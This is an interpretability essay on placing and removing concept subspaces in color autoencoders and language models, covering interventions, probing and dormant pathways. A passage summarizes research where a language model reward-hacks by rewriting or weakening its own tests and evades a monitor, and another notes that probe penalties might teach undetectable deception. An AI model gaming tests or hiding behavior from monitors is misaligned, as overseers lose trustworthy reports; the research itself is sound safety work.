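The only concept penalty in the hue-plane run was the subspace term for vibrant colors. (The notebook's introduction also lists an anchor for red, but the code doesn't use one in training.) The term kept vivid colors close to the plane, as intended. Across 60 runs, its average value on fully vivid validation colors was 0.0066, which would put a typical vivid color about 5 degrees out of the plane.

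The subspace penalty does not act on grays. The training grid contains eight grays, which come up about 1,500 times in total and never carry a label, so ℓ is always 0 for them. The penalty is the same for a gray at (1, 0, 0, 0), in the middle of the reds, as for a gray at (0, 0, 1, 0). If the grays end up in the third and fourth dimensions, reconstruction, separation, or both must have moved them there, since those are the only other terms.

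Reconstruction can push the grays off the hue circle. The colors with a vibrancy of 1 form a closed loop around the RGB cube, and the points of length 1 in the latent space's hue plane form a circle. If the loop wraps once around the circle, it covers every point, so a gray on the circle would have to share its activation with some hue. The decoder can give only one output for each activation, so if middle gray shared a point with pure red, the best compromise would be (0.75, 0.25, 0.25), with a mean squared error of 0.0625 for each color. The trained networks have errors below 0.001 on every color in the notebook's test table, so the grays can't be on the circle.

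But a gray can be off the circle without being at a right angle to the hue plane. At (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0), it would be 53 degrees from the nearest vivid color, far enough for the decoder to tell them apart, but would still have a large component in the hue plane. The separation penalty wouldn't push it further from the vivid colors, because the penalty is practically zero beyond 26 degrees.

Crowding could move the grays further from the hue circle. Separation acts between neighbors, so it tends to spread the colors over the whole sphere. If the encoder's output changes gradually from vivid to muted to gray, the muted colors take up the space next to the hue circle and push the grays to the region farthest from it. The points in that region have the form (0, 0, r, s) and are all exactly 90 degrees from the hue circle. They form a second circle, and the line of grays from black to white could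 lie along it.

This explanation is plausible, and it fits the plots in *Experiment 2.7*, where brightness varies around the edge of the two non-hue dimensions and vivid colors sit in the middle. A point at the edge has nearly all its length in those two dimensions. But the plots show only one network, trained with an additional anchor for red, and the explanation isn't a proof. The encoder starts from random weights, the separation penalty is weak, and the weights on both added loss terms fall to zero by step 1,425, leaving only reconstruction for the last 75 steps. A network could meet every training target reasonably well with its grays tilted partly into the hue plane.

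Fraser and Wielopolski could have constrained the position of the grays by labeling some of them and applying the anti-subspace term to them. They didn't, so the position is an empirical result that needs to be tested in each trained network. This result is more interesting than a constraint would have been because it suggests that labeling one of two complementary concepts may be enough to separate them.

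### Constraining axes or gradients instead

Other methods also assign concepts to known places during training. Concept whitening, which Chen, Bei and Rudin introduced in 2020 for image recognition, replaces one of the network's normalization layers with two operations. The first, whitening, shifts and mixes the coordinates so that each has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated across the data. The second rotates the result so that examples of each chosen concept score high on that concept's axis. Fraser and Wielopolski note that this requires a dataset of examples for each concept, which is more supervision than their own method needs.

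Whitening makes the coordinates uncorrelated across all inputs, gray or vivid, labeled or not, which concept anchoring doesn't guarantee. But uncorrelated coordinates can still depend on each other, as the sphere example showed. Whitening also doesn't confine a concept to its axis. It favors high scores on that axis for examples of the concept, but doesn't push their scores everywhere else toward zero, as the subspace penalty does.

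A neural network learns by computing a gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and adjusting the weights to reduce the loss. Gradient routing (Cloud et al., 2024) blocks part of the gradient for chosen examples, so that they can change only chosen parts of the network. In the color autoencoder, one could block the gradient through the third and fourth latent dimensions for colors labeled vibrant. Those colors would then affect training only through the first two dimensions. Their other two coordinates would not necessarily be zero, though, because unlabeled colors would still change the weights that produce those coordinates.

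Gradient routing is usually used to remove unwanted knowledge by directing it to one set of weights and then deleting those weights. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) removes biology knowledge from language models this way with a variant called SGTM, and finds that SGTM preserves more of the other knowledge than earlier variants do. The original variant also trained inefficiently. At the end of training, its losses on both the knowledge to keep and the knowledge to remove were about as high as those of a model trained on weakly filtered data had been when that model was 20 percent of the way through its own training.

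*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its developers didn't intend. Its method, GRAFT, adds two sets of new neurons to a language model, one to keep and one to throw away. During training, a monitor flags suspicious outputs, which update only the throwaway neurons. All other outputs update both sets. The monitor never changes the reward, so evading it earns the model no extra reward.

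In one experiment, a model with 8 billion parameters solved arithmetic puzzles in code and also returned the test that checked its answer. It could cheat in three ways, but the monitor could detect only one, replacing the test with one that always passes. When Ward and colleagues penalized flagged outputs, the model stopped doing this but deleted a constraint from the test in about 26 percent of its attempts. With GRAFT, the full model cheated in up to 38 percent of attempts, and deleting the throwaway neurons reduced all kinds of cheating to nearly zero. On a version of the task where cheating was impossible, the model still solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than it had before training. A control run with the same two sets of neurons but no routing cheated in about 22 percent of attempts after the deletion, so the routing contributed to the reduction in cheating.

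GRAFT provides much stronger evidence of practical use than anything from color autoencoders, but little evidence about orthogonal subspaces, because it assigns behaviors to weights. Both sets of neurons add their outputs to the same activations, and no loss term keeps those outputs orthogonal. With GRAFT, a developer can delete a behavior without knowing which directions represented it.

In the proposal, Fraser argues that concept anchoring has a compensating advantage over gradient routing, because one can use the geometry to bound the side effects of removing a concept before running the intervention, whereas with gradient routing one has to measure them. This is partly right. Removing the component along v changes an activation by exactly |ẑ · v|, so an activation at a right angle to v doesn't change. But predicting the effect on a given color also requires knowing where the encoder puts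 that color and how strongly the decoder responds. In the paper, Fraser and Wielopolski assume that the decoder is roughly linear over short distances and that colors similar to red lie close to its anchor. They describe the second assumption as an empirical relationship that training brings about, and it needs checking for the grays.

### Objections to placing concepts in advance

*Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a 2026 post that summarizes the paper, answers several objections, including that many concepts are not linear. Its reply is that a concept can have any shape that fits inside the chosen subspace, as the circle of hues fits inside a plane. If the shape is unknown, one can reserve more dimensions than the concept is likely to need. Even if the concept uses only some of them, anyone who looks for it later has a smaller region to search.

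The authors call this last idea speculative. One drawback is that other information can end up in the spare dimensions, as it did in the plain anchored design, where removing the red dimension also damaged cyan. Repulsive terms can keep other information out, but they require more schedules and leave less room for everything else. The reply also works only if someone can recognize examples of the concept well enough to label them, which is easy for red and hard for deception.

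A more serious objection is that training on a network's internal representations teaches it to hide them. For example, penalizing a language model whenever a probe detects deception in its activations might make the model honest, or it might make the model deceive in a form the probe can't detect. The post answers that concept anchoring adds no pressure against representing any concept. It only specifies where the concept should be represented, and the concept is removed after training, when the network can no longer adapt to the removal.

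This answer works for the attractive terms, which add no penalty if the network represents vividness in the hue plane. It works less well for the repulsive terms, which act on every color. Pure red carries no label in 92 percent of its appearances, and each of those appearances adds a penalty for using red's own dimension, at least early in training. This puts some pressure on the network to keep a copy of red elsewhere. A language model has far more room for such a copy than a color autoencoder, which passes everything through four or five numbers.

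The authors also concede in the post that they had missed gradient routing, which the paper should have discussed, and that the color networks needed a lot of training for such a simple task. They expect the overhead to be modest in larger models, where the placed concepts would be a much smaller share of what the network learns.

### From autoencoders to transformers

In that post, transformers were still the most pressing next step. The open questions included which layers to apply the penalties to and whether a transformer could bypass an anchored concept by fetching the same information from an earlier word. Fraser began this work in July 2026 with a small transformer whose activations have 64 dimensions. It learns color equations such as "red + blue = purple" from a vocabulary of 216 colors.

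According to Fraser's progress reports, red moved to its assigned direction and accuracy on the equations stayed essentially the same. Each label now marks an equation as containing something red but doesn't identify the word, so the anchor penalty acts mainly on whichever position in the equation is already closest to the anchor. A constant weight was enough for the anchor, but the anti-subspace term still needed its schedule, because a constant weight with the same total strength spoiled the gradual falloff from red to less red colors. As of the latest report, Fraser had not tried to remove red from the transformer.

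In the first anchored transformer, Fraser left out the repulsive terms, and the anchor pulled the whole color space toward red's direction, including the unlabeled colors. This was probably possible because, in 64 dimensions, all the colors can share a component along one direction and still differ in the other 63. The autoencoder has only four dimensions, so its grays may separate from the hues only because there is so little room.

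## Removing one subspace and measuring the other

Training can move vivid colors into a chosen plane of the latent space, but an intervention is needed to show whether the decoder treats that plane as separate from the rest. In both autoencoders and language models, the test consists of obtaining two subspaces, changing the activations in one, and measuring the behavior that depends on each. A mistake at any step can lead to the wrong conclusion, in either direction, about whether the network keeps the two concepts separate.

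### Obtaining the subspaces

Sparse Concept Anchoring fixes the hue plane in advance, during training. Planes that training hasn't fixed have to be found by a search. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at a right angle to the first, and so on. To find a hue plane, one could run the network on colors that differ only in hue and keep the first two components. The result depends on the inputs, so if the yellows in the set are lighter than the blues, the plane will also capture some lightness.

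The weights of a linear probe also give a direction, but the direction that reads a concept can differ from the one that carries it, as in the coin network. Suppressing the direction that reads t in that network, (0, 1), would set the reading of t to 0 but would also change the reading of s to s + t.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, search for subspaces by their effects. Their method, distributed alignment search, starts from a hypothesis about the intermediate values a network computes. They illustrate it with a tiny network that takes two inputs, p and q, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden units are

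h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

and it answers "true" when h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. For p = 0 and q = 1, the hidden activation is (−0.34, 0.94) and the answer is "false". For p = q = 1, it is (0.60, 1.28) and the answer is "true".

The hidden activation is (p, q) rotated by 20 degrees, so h₁ depends on both p and q. Copying h₁ from the second run into the first gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, and the answer is still "false". If h₁ stored p, the copy would have changed the answer to "true", since q is already 1. If we instead undo the rotation, copy the first coordinate and rotate again, we get (0.60, 1.28) and the answer "true".

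In a larger network nobody knows the rotation, so the method finds one by gradient descent while the network's own weights stay fixed. Each training step swaps some rotated coordinates between two inputs and adjusts the rotation to move the output toward the answer the hypothesis predicts. The score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer. Geiger and colleagues tried this on a network that classifies whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. They hypothesized that the network first computes whether the objects in each pair are equal. The best learned rotation reached 100 percent, compared with 60 percent for the best groups of individual neurons found by brute-force search.

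The method learns a rotation, so the subspaces it assigns to different variables are always orthogonal. Principal components are always orthogonal too. We can therefore learn about the network only by changing these subspaces and observing the effects, not from the fact that they are orthogonal.

Perfect accuracy can also mislead about what a subspace contains. In a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another, a subspace seemed to represent whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". A second learned rotation split it almost perfectly into representations of the individual words. In the equality network, a similar attempt to extract the identity of the first object did no better than chance.

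### Changing the activation

Let z be an activation and z_A its component in subspace A. The common interventions subtract z_A and differ in what they put in its place:

| Intervention | New activation | Squared length |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression | z − z_A | ‖z‖² − ‖z_A‖² |
| Mean replacement | z − z_A + μ_A | ‖z‖² − ‖z_A‖² + ‖μ_A‖² |
| Optimized constant | z − z_A + k | ‖z‖² − ‖z_A‖² + ‖k‖² |
| Interchange | z − z_A + s_A | ‖z‖² − ‖z_A‖² + ‖s_A‖² |

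Here μ_A is the average component in A over many inputs, k is a vector in A chosen to minimize the average loss after the replacement, and s_A is the component in A of the activation for another input. All four leave the part of z orthogonal to A unchanged. Each has variations. For example, Fraser and Wielopolski also define a one-sided suppression, which acts only on activations that point toward the concept.

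An activation's length matters in the color autoencoder because the decoder receives only activations of length 1 during training. Suppressing the hue plane turns the earlier muted red, (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0), into (0, 0, 0.8, 0), which has length 0.8, so training did not determine how the decoder should handle it. Fraser and Wielopolski expected the decoder to fall back on its biases, the constants it adds regardless of the input, and assumed that these give middle gray.

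Replacing the component with its mean often produces more ordinary activations, but it doesn't help with hue. If the hues are spread evenly around a circle, their mean is at the center, so replacing the component with its mean is the same as suppressing it. Fraser and Wielopolski suggest using an optimized constant instead, a method from Li and Janson. This constant works better with the decoder, but no single constant gives every color the right length. A pure gray already has length 1 in the gray plane, so any nonzero constant makes it too long, while a vivid color needs a constant of length 1.

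An interchange can stay on the sphere if the two colors are equally vivid. For example, copying the hue component of a muted green at (−0.3, 0.52, 0.8, 0) into the muted red gives an activation of length 1, since both hue components have length 0.6. Copying the hue component of a vivid green at (−0.5, 0.87, 0, 0) instead gives (−0.5, 0.87, 0.8, 0), which has length 1.28.

One could also rotate the activation out of the hue plane along the sphere. Fraser and Wielopolski tried a partial version of this for red, called repulsion. It keeps the activation's length at 1, but it has to lengthen the other components. In general, no intervention can change the length of the hue component without changing either the gray component or the total length.

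The same problem arises with shapes other than spheres. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of activations that fill a disc of radius r. With coordinates measured from the center, combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the center and therefore outside the disc. The paper shows that enough swaps of this kind will produce a point outside a set of almost any shape. The exception is a box with its sides parallel to the swapped coordinates.

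### Measuring both effects

The test compares the cross-effect with the intended effect, which is the damage to behavior that depends on the concept in the altered subspace. In the color autoencoder, arithmetic separates the two. The difference between the true color and the output splits into a gray part and a chromatic part, just as a color does. If Δm is the error in the mean of the three channels and Δc is the error in the chromatic part, then

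MSE = (Δm)² + ⅓‖Δc‖²

Suppose the decoder turns a pink, (1, 0.5, 0.5), into the gray (0.6, 0.6, 0.6). The mean squared error is 0.06, with 0.056 from the chromatic part and 0.004 from the gray part. Nearly all the damage is to the chromatic information, which the total alone would not show.

Before dividing one error by the other, we need to put both on a common scale. We can do this by expressing each rise in error as a percentage of the corresponding error for a decoder that has no information about the input. On the 512-color training grid, the best such decoder always outputs middle gray, with a gray error of 0.036 and a chromatic error of 0.071.

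Here is an example with invented numbers. A researcher trains ten color autoencoders from different random starting weights, known as seeds. In each network, she suppresses the hue plane, the gray plane and a randomly chosen plane. These are the median rises in error over the ten networks:

| Suppressed plane (invented data) | Chromatic error | Gray error | Cross-effect ÷ intended effect |
|---|---|---|---|
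| Hue plane | 90% | 5% | 0.06 |
| Gray plane | 20% | 80% | 0.25 |
| Random plane | 45% | 40% | not applicable |

Suppressing the hue plane destroys most of the chromatic information and little of the gray. The random plane rules out the explanation that gray information is just hard to damage. But suppressing the gray plane destroys a fifth of the chromatic information, so the separation is much better in one direction than in the other. The ratio summarizes this, but it should be reported with both effects because it becomes meaningless when the intended effect is close to zero.

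Even with a median of 5 percent, suppressing the hue plane might raise the gray error by 40 percent in one of the ten networks. Fraser and Wielopolski trained 60 networks per experiment and displayed one of the most selective, which shows what the method can achieve but not its typical result. They also report the spread across all 60, which was small for suppressing red and much larger for weight ablation.

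An average over all the colors can also hide a loss that affects only some of them. The eight pure grays might lose no gray information while the 42 fully vivid colors lose 30 percent of theirs, because the decoder computes the vivid colors' gray parts from the hue plane. Testing inputs that vary one factor at a time would reveal this. For example, the dark red and the pink from earlier have the same chromatic part and differ only in their grays. If the gray information is independent of the hue plane, the decoder's outputs for these two colors should differ in gray by as much after the suppression as before.

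Random subspaces are a weaker control in large networks. In d dimensions, a random plane contains on average 2/d of an activation's squared length, which is half in four dimensions but only 0.05 percent in 4,096. Suppressing a random plane in a language model therefore does almost nothing, and nearly any meaningful plane looks important by comparison. A fairer control is a random plane drawn from the directions in which the activations vary most, or one whose removal takes away as much variation as removing the plane being tested.

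A learned subspace also needs a control for the search that found it. Geiger and colleagues ran distributed alignment search on untrained networks that performed at chance. The search failed when the hidden layer was small, but its accuracy rose as the hidden layer grew far larger than the input. With enough dimensions, a search can find a way to steer even a network with random weights.

### Scores for language models

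A language model's errors don't divide as neatly as errors in color, so a test has to choose behaviors to represent each concept. RAVEL, a benchmark released by Huang and colleagues in 2024, uses facts about entities such as cities. If a subspace holds a city's country, copying its contents from Tokyo to Paris should make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answers about Paris's other attributes. The overall score is the average of two parts: how often the target attribute changes as intended, and how often the other attributes stay the same. An intervention that did nothing would get 0 on the first part and 100 on the second, for an average of 50, so readers need to see both parts.

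Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, apply a similar test to mathematical reasoning. They use a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They trained it with a penalty on overlap between features, inserted it halfway through a 2-billion-parameter language model, and fine-tuned the model around it. One problem asks how many pages Mike writes in a year. When they replaced the "Mike" feature with one associated with the prefix "aqua", the model wrote about Aquaman and still gave the right answer, 624. They repeated such replacements for 12 first-name features and 3,960 problems, and scored whether the new name appeared and whether the reasoning stayed intact. They report that the penalty made interventions more isolated without reducing the model's performance.

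Miller and colleagues also derive an upper limit on side effects in a simplified linear model. Changing feature j by an amount δ adds a term to the limit proportional to

δ² × Σ cos²θ_jk, summed over all other features k

where θ_jk is the angle between features j and k. For 65,536 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the sum is about 16, although nearly every pair is close to a right angle. The actual side effect can be much smaller than the limit, since the disturbances may cancel or may not affect the output.

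### Reading a concept after its removal

Leakage requires a different measurement, because a decoder may recover information that the network never uses. Researchers remove a subspace and train a decoder to recover the concept from what remains. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a linear probe, projects out the probe's direction, and repeats this on the remainder until the probes fail. LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead calculates the smallest change to the activations that gives every class the same mean.

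A linear probe computes a score w · z + b. If vivid and muted colors have the same mean activation, the probe's average score is the same for both groups, whatever its weights. A probe trained with any of the usual loss functions can therefore do no better than one that ignores the activation.

But the groups can still differ in other ways. In the earlier sphere example, LEACE would remove nothing from z₃, even though the square of z₃ varies with how vivid the color is. The color network's decoder has a nonlinear hidden layer, so it could use this information. Checking for leakage therefore requires training nonlinear decoders as well as linear ones.

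*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* sets out what it would take for a subspace to hold all of a concept and nothing else. Let a be the concept, such as whether a verb is singular or plural, and w the next word. Let z_A be the component of z in the concept's subspace, and z_B the component orthogonal to it. There are four criteria. The last column gives the scores for verb number in GPT-2 Large, with 1 as the ideal:

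| Criterion | Condition | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure: the rest of the space reveals nothing about the concept | I(a; z_B) = 0 | 0.78 |
| Encapsulation: the subspace reveals everything about the concept | I(a; z_A) = I(a; z) | 0.52 |
| Containment: the subspace reveals nothing else about the next word | I(w; z_A given a) = 0 | 0.87 |
| Stability: the rest of the space keeps all other information about the next word | I(w; z_B given a) = I(w; z given a) | 1.00 |

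Containment corresponds to exclusivity.

Measuring these quantities on ordinary text would fail because number can be correlated with other features of the text. Suppose a language used "go" only in the singular, as "goes", and "walk" only in the plural. The choice of verb would then reveal the number, even if number had its own subspace, so passing the erasure criterion would require erasing the verb's identity as well. The paper therefore treats z_A and z_B as independent. In effect, it combines the number component from one context with everything else from another, and scores the model's own predictions for these combinations.

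The scores in the table are for a one-dimensional subspace that LEACE found. Averaged over all the concepts and models tested, the scores were 0.64 for erasure, 0.50 for encapsulation, 0.77 for containment and 0.83 for stability. Swapping the number component still made the models choose the requested verb form almost as accurately as they normally choose the correct one. Since a subspace that only half met the encapsulation criterion could control the behavior, such control is weak evidence that a subspace holds all of a concept, or only that concept.

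### Success through a dormant pathway

An intervention can also have the intended effect by a route that the network never normally takes. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies a number x. Its hidden activation is (x, 0, x), and its output is

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The third unit carries the signal. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The second would affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant.

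Now run the network on x = 1, with the hidden activation (1, 0, 1), and copy in the component along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run on x = 5. The general formula for copying a component from activation s into activation z is

z′ = z + (s · v − z · v) v

which here gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as if the intervention had replaced the stored number, but h₃ is still 1. The variation in the disconnected unit has switched on the dormant one.

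Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, so the right answer is "Mary". They used distributed alignment search to find a direction inside one layer that seemed to encode which name came first. Copying the component along this direction reduced the log-odds of the right name by 46.7 percent, but by only 13.5 percent after they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the output of the following weights. Copying the layer's entire activation slightly raised the log-odds. They found an effective direction even after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

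The result was different for a direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Copying the component along this direction reduced the preference by 141 percent, enough to reverse it on average, and the reduction was still 128 percent after the ignored part was removed. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for subspaces in bottlenecks like the residual stream, where the signal can't bypass the intervention, and using evidence besides the final output. The color autoencoder's latent space is also such a bottleneck.

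Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as facts about how networks distribute information. They mainly argue that genuine directions also fail the diagnostic test. In the copying network, everyone agrees that (0, 0, 1) carries the signal. But the output weights are (0, 2, 1), so part of this direction also has no effect on the output. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and copying along this remainder changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, 20 percent of the full effect.

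That figure depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues did in their code, copying along it gives the full output of 5. But the disputed direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, then passes the test too. The network has one output, and only one direction affects it, so every remainder becomes that direction after rescaling. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test can't distinguish genuine from spurious directions in this network, although the 20 percent is not a good reason. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, because rotating the hidden layer swaps the roles of the two directions. They base their argument on GPT-2, where layers are real components with different functions.

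The two sides also disagree about the evidence there. The direction inside the layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to find any structure, and note that they routinely see much higher accuracies, such as 85 percent in another model. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components usually share such a task, so a shift of almost half the log-odds by one component is substantial.

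Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how readily a search uses dormant pathways by planting some. They added units to four language models that activate only when a signal exceeds the highest value it reaches on any benchmark prompt. The models' normal behavior stayed the same, and by switching the added units off, Liu and Chen could tell which interventions had relied on them. One task was to continue a sentence about a king or a queen with "he" or "she". When distributed alignment search ran on the altered models, between 81 and 100 percent of its successes on this task came mainly through the planted pathways. (This excludes a subtler kind of pathway, in which every neuron stays within its normal range.)

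Planted pathways don't show how common natural ones are. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions relied on later neurons being outside their normal range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 percent for one task, but Liu and Chen had deliberately barred that search from the genuine subspace. The low figures for GPT-2 and Pythia favor Wu and colleagues' view that the problem is less widespread than Makelov and colleagues suspected. However, the check often misses pathways whose neurons all stay within their normal ranges.

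A test of independence can be misleading if it uses a search trained to change one concept while preserving another. The search could meet both goals through a dormant pathway, and the low cross-effect would then be a property of that pathway, not of how the network normally handles the two concepts. A plane chosen before training avoids this particular problem because no search has optimized it for its effects.

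### Unfamiliar activations

Even without a search, an intervention can produce activations unlike any the network normally computes. Grant and colleagues found that three common methods (adding mean differences, substituting a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and distributed alignment search) all moved activations away from their natural distribution. They also cite experiments that multiplied a feature's value by up to 15.

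Some changes to an activation z are harmless. If W is the next layer's weight matrix and a change δ satisfies Wδ = 0, then W(z + δ) = Wz, and the rest of the network receives the same input as it would without the change. Other changes activate dormant pathways or alter behavior that the experimenter isn't measuring.

Distance alone doesn't show whether an intervention worked through a planted pathway or normally. Liu and Chen scored several distance measures by how often each ranked an intervention that worked through a planted pathway above one that worked normally. Guessing would score 0.5. On the pronoun task, the distance to the nearest natural activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so interventions that used the planted pathways were, if anything, closer to normal. A better method was to rerun the model with every later neuron held within its usual range for that answer and see how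 much of the effect disappeared. This scored at least 0.82 when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models when it didn't.

In the color autoencoder, suppression could mislead in either direction. For example, shortening the muted red's activation to 0.8 might make the decoder output the wrong gray, even if the gray plane contains all the information about gray. The change in length would then cause the cross-effect. Interchanging two equally vivid colors changes the hue but keeps the length at 1, so if the cross-effect disappears, the length was responsible.

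A test can also give a false clean result. If the decoder outputs middle gray for any activation it can't decode, a test on middle gray will show no damage, however much information the intervention has destroyed. The same test on black and white would reveal the loss.

Researchers can also try to keep the altered activations realistic. Grant and colleagues added a loss term to distributed alignment search that pulls altered activations toward natural ones. In a model with 7 billion parameters, this reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy. Liu and Chen instead penalized unnatural activity in later layers. In GPT-2, this cut the share of the search's successes that came mainly through planted pathways from nearly all to under 5 percent. The penalty did not help when they excluded the genuine subspace from the search, which still found false successes.

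### Measurements that are too coarse

A real cross-effect can fail to appear in the results. In the GPT-2 experiment, only 4.2 percent of answers changed, while the log-odds moved by 46.7 percent. That shift is a large change in behavior, whatever the direction's normal role. Because an answer changes only when the damage crosses a threshold, a test of whether a second concept is unaffected should measure probabilities or continuous errors. Later layers may also compensate for a removal, which would hide damage at the output.

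Rounding has a similar effect on colors. A mean squared error of 0.004 rounds to 0.00 at two decimal places, but a gray with that error can be off by 0.063 in every channel, or 16 levels on a screen with 256 levels per channel.

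## What happened when the hue dimensions were removed from a color autoencoder

Fraser and Wielopolski ran half of this test on the network they had based their claim about grays on. They removed the two latent dimensions assigned to vibrant colors and measured the mean squared error for twelve vivid colors and five grays.

The hue dimensions were removed in two ways. Suppression sets the two coordinates to zero after the network has scaled the activation to length 1. Weight ablation zeroes the weights that write to and read from the two dimensions, so it takes effect before the scaling. In the paper's table, suppression raised the error by 0.18 for red, 0.14 for lime, 0.26 for cyan and 0.20 for purple. Weight ablation raised it by 0.33, 0.16, 0.31 and 0.19, respectively. Neither method changed the error for black, middle gray or white, to two decimal places.

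### The grays

*Experiment 2.7.1* reports errors to nine decimal places, enough to show small effects on the grays that two decimal places could hide. Suppressing the hue dimensions raised the errors of the five grays by between 0.0002 and 0.0010, with the largest rise for white. On a screen with 256 levels per channel, white was off by about 2 levels before the suppression and by 8 or 9 after it. A decoder that had lost all information about these five grays would do best by always outputting middle gray, with an average error of 0.125. The average rise was about 0.4 percent of that.

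Black and white are the most informative of the five, since each would have an error of 0.25 if the decoder had output middle gray. The decoder still reproduced both almost exactly, and weight ablation gave nearly the same figures. In this network, the decoder barely needs the hue plane to reproduce a pure gray.

The table contains only fully vivid colors and pure grays. For the muted colors in between, the notebook plots error against vibrancy. If suppression replaced each color with its own gray part, a color of vibrancy v would have an error between v²/6 and 2v²/9, depending on its hue. Squared vibrancy accounts for 89 percent of the variation in the errors after suppression, so the error grows roughly as the square of vibrancy.

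### What suppression left of the vivid colors

The errors for vivid colors can also show what happened to their gray parts. The paper doesn't attempt this, and the arithmetic that follows is not from its authors. Suppose the decoder outputs some gray (g, g, g) for a color with gray part m and chromatic part c. The error is then

MSE = ‖c‖²/3 + (m − g)²

No choice of g can reduce the first term, which is 2/9 (about 0.222) for red. For colors halfway between a primary and a secondary, such as the notebook's lime, (0.5, 1, 0), it is 1/6 (about 0.167).

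| Color | RGB | Lowest error for any gray output | Error after suppression | Error after weight ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0, 0) | 0.222 | 0.182 | 0.333 |
| Orange | (1, 0.5, 0) | 0.167 | 0.124 | 0.156 |
| Yellow | (1, 1, 0) | 0.222 | 0.175 | 0.318 |
| Lime | (0.5, 1, 0) | 0.167 | 0.145 | 0.160 |
| Green | (0, 1, 0) | 0.222 | 0.224 | 0.313 |
| Teal | (0, 1, 0.5) | 0.167 | 0.190 | 0.174 |
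| Cyan | (0, 1, 1) | 0.222 | 0.261 | 0.315 |
| Azure | (0, 0.5, 1) | 0.167 | 0.216 | 0.181 |
| Blue | (0, 0, 1) | 0.222 | 0.271 | 0.333 |
| Purple | (0.5, 0, 1) | 0.167 | 0.196 | 0.189 |
| Magenta | (1, 0, 1) | 0.222 | 0.241 | 0.253 |
| Pink | (1, 0, 0.5) | 0.167 | 0.151 | 0.187 |

After suppression, only the warm colors, from pink through red, orange and yellow to lime, have errors below their limits, so their outputs can't have been fully gray. Some information about hue may have survived, but if every output had kept a little of its true hue and the right gray, all twelve colors would be below their limits.

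An orange cast shared by all the outputs fits the errors better. In this model, suppression turns each vivid color into a gray with the same channel mean, then adds 0.06 to red and 0.01 to green and subtracts 0.07 from blue. This predicts all twelve errors to within 0.01, giving 0.185 for red and 0.265 for cyan, for example. The cast slightly lowers the error for warm colors and slightly raises it for cool ones, but it is the same for every input, so it carries no information about the input color.

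Pure grays don't have this cast, which would have added about 0.003 to their errors. The cast probably comes from the length of the activations. Removing the hue component barely shortens a gray's activation, but it leaves a vivid color's activation close to the origin, where the decoder never received an activation during training.

The grays seem to have the correct mean, which is more surprising because vivid colors lie so close to the hue plane. If the decoder computed their gray parts entirely from that plane, suppression would have erased those parts too, and the decoder would have given red and cyan roughly the same output. Red and cyan are opposite corners of the cube, so in each channel one is 0 and the other is 1, and any single output for both must have errors that add up to at least 0.5. Two grays with the correct means would give 0.444. The actual sums are 0.443 for red and cyan,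 0.446 for yellow and blue, and 0.465 for green and magenta.

So the decoder still produced different outputs for opposite colors, apparently because a vivid color's small component outside the hue plane indicates how light or dark its gray part is. This supports a stronger version of the claim about grays, in which the third and fourth dimensions also hold at least some of the gray information for vivid colors. It fits the paper's caption, which describes suppression as preserving brightness, if brightness is the mean of the three channels. However, this explanation is inferred from error figures for one network, and it requires the decoder to respond strongly to small components near the origin. Looking at the output colors could test that requirement.

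### Why weight ablation turned red black

Weight ablation did not preserve the mean. In the later network, the errors for red and blue match 1/3 to seven decimal places. A gray output g has that error only if (1/3 − g)² = 1/9, so g is either 0 or 2/3. In the earlier run, *Experiment 2.7*, weight ablation turned primary colors nearly black, secondary colors nearly white, and the hues halfway between them middle gray. So g is 0 here too, and red and blue became exactly black (the evaluation clips outputs to the range from 0 to 1). The same calculation gives gray values of about 0.03 for green, 0.97 for cyan, 0.98 for yellow and 0.84 for magenta.

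The ablated network reconstructs each of the six primary and secondary colors less accurately than a decoder that always outputs middle gray, which would have an error of 0.25 for each color.

The scaling step explains the difference between the two interventions. Take an invented network in which black is at (0, 0, −0.8, 0.6) and white at (0, 0, 0.8, 0.6). Suppose that for a vivid red the encoder outputs

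z = (5, 0, −0.4, 0.3)

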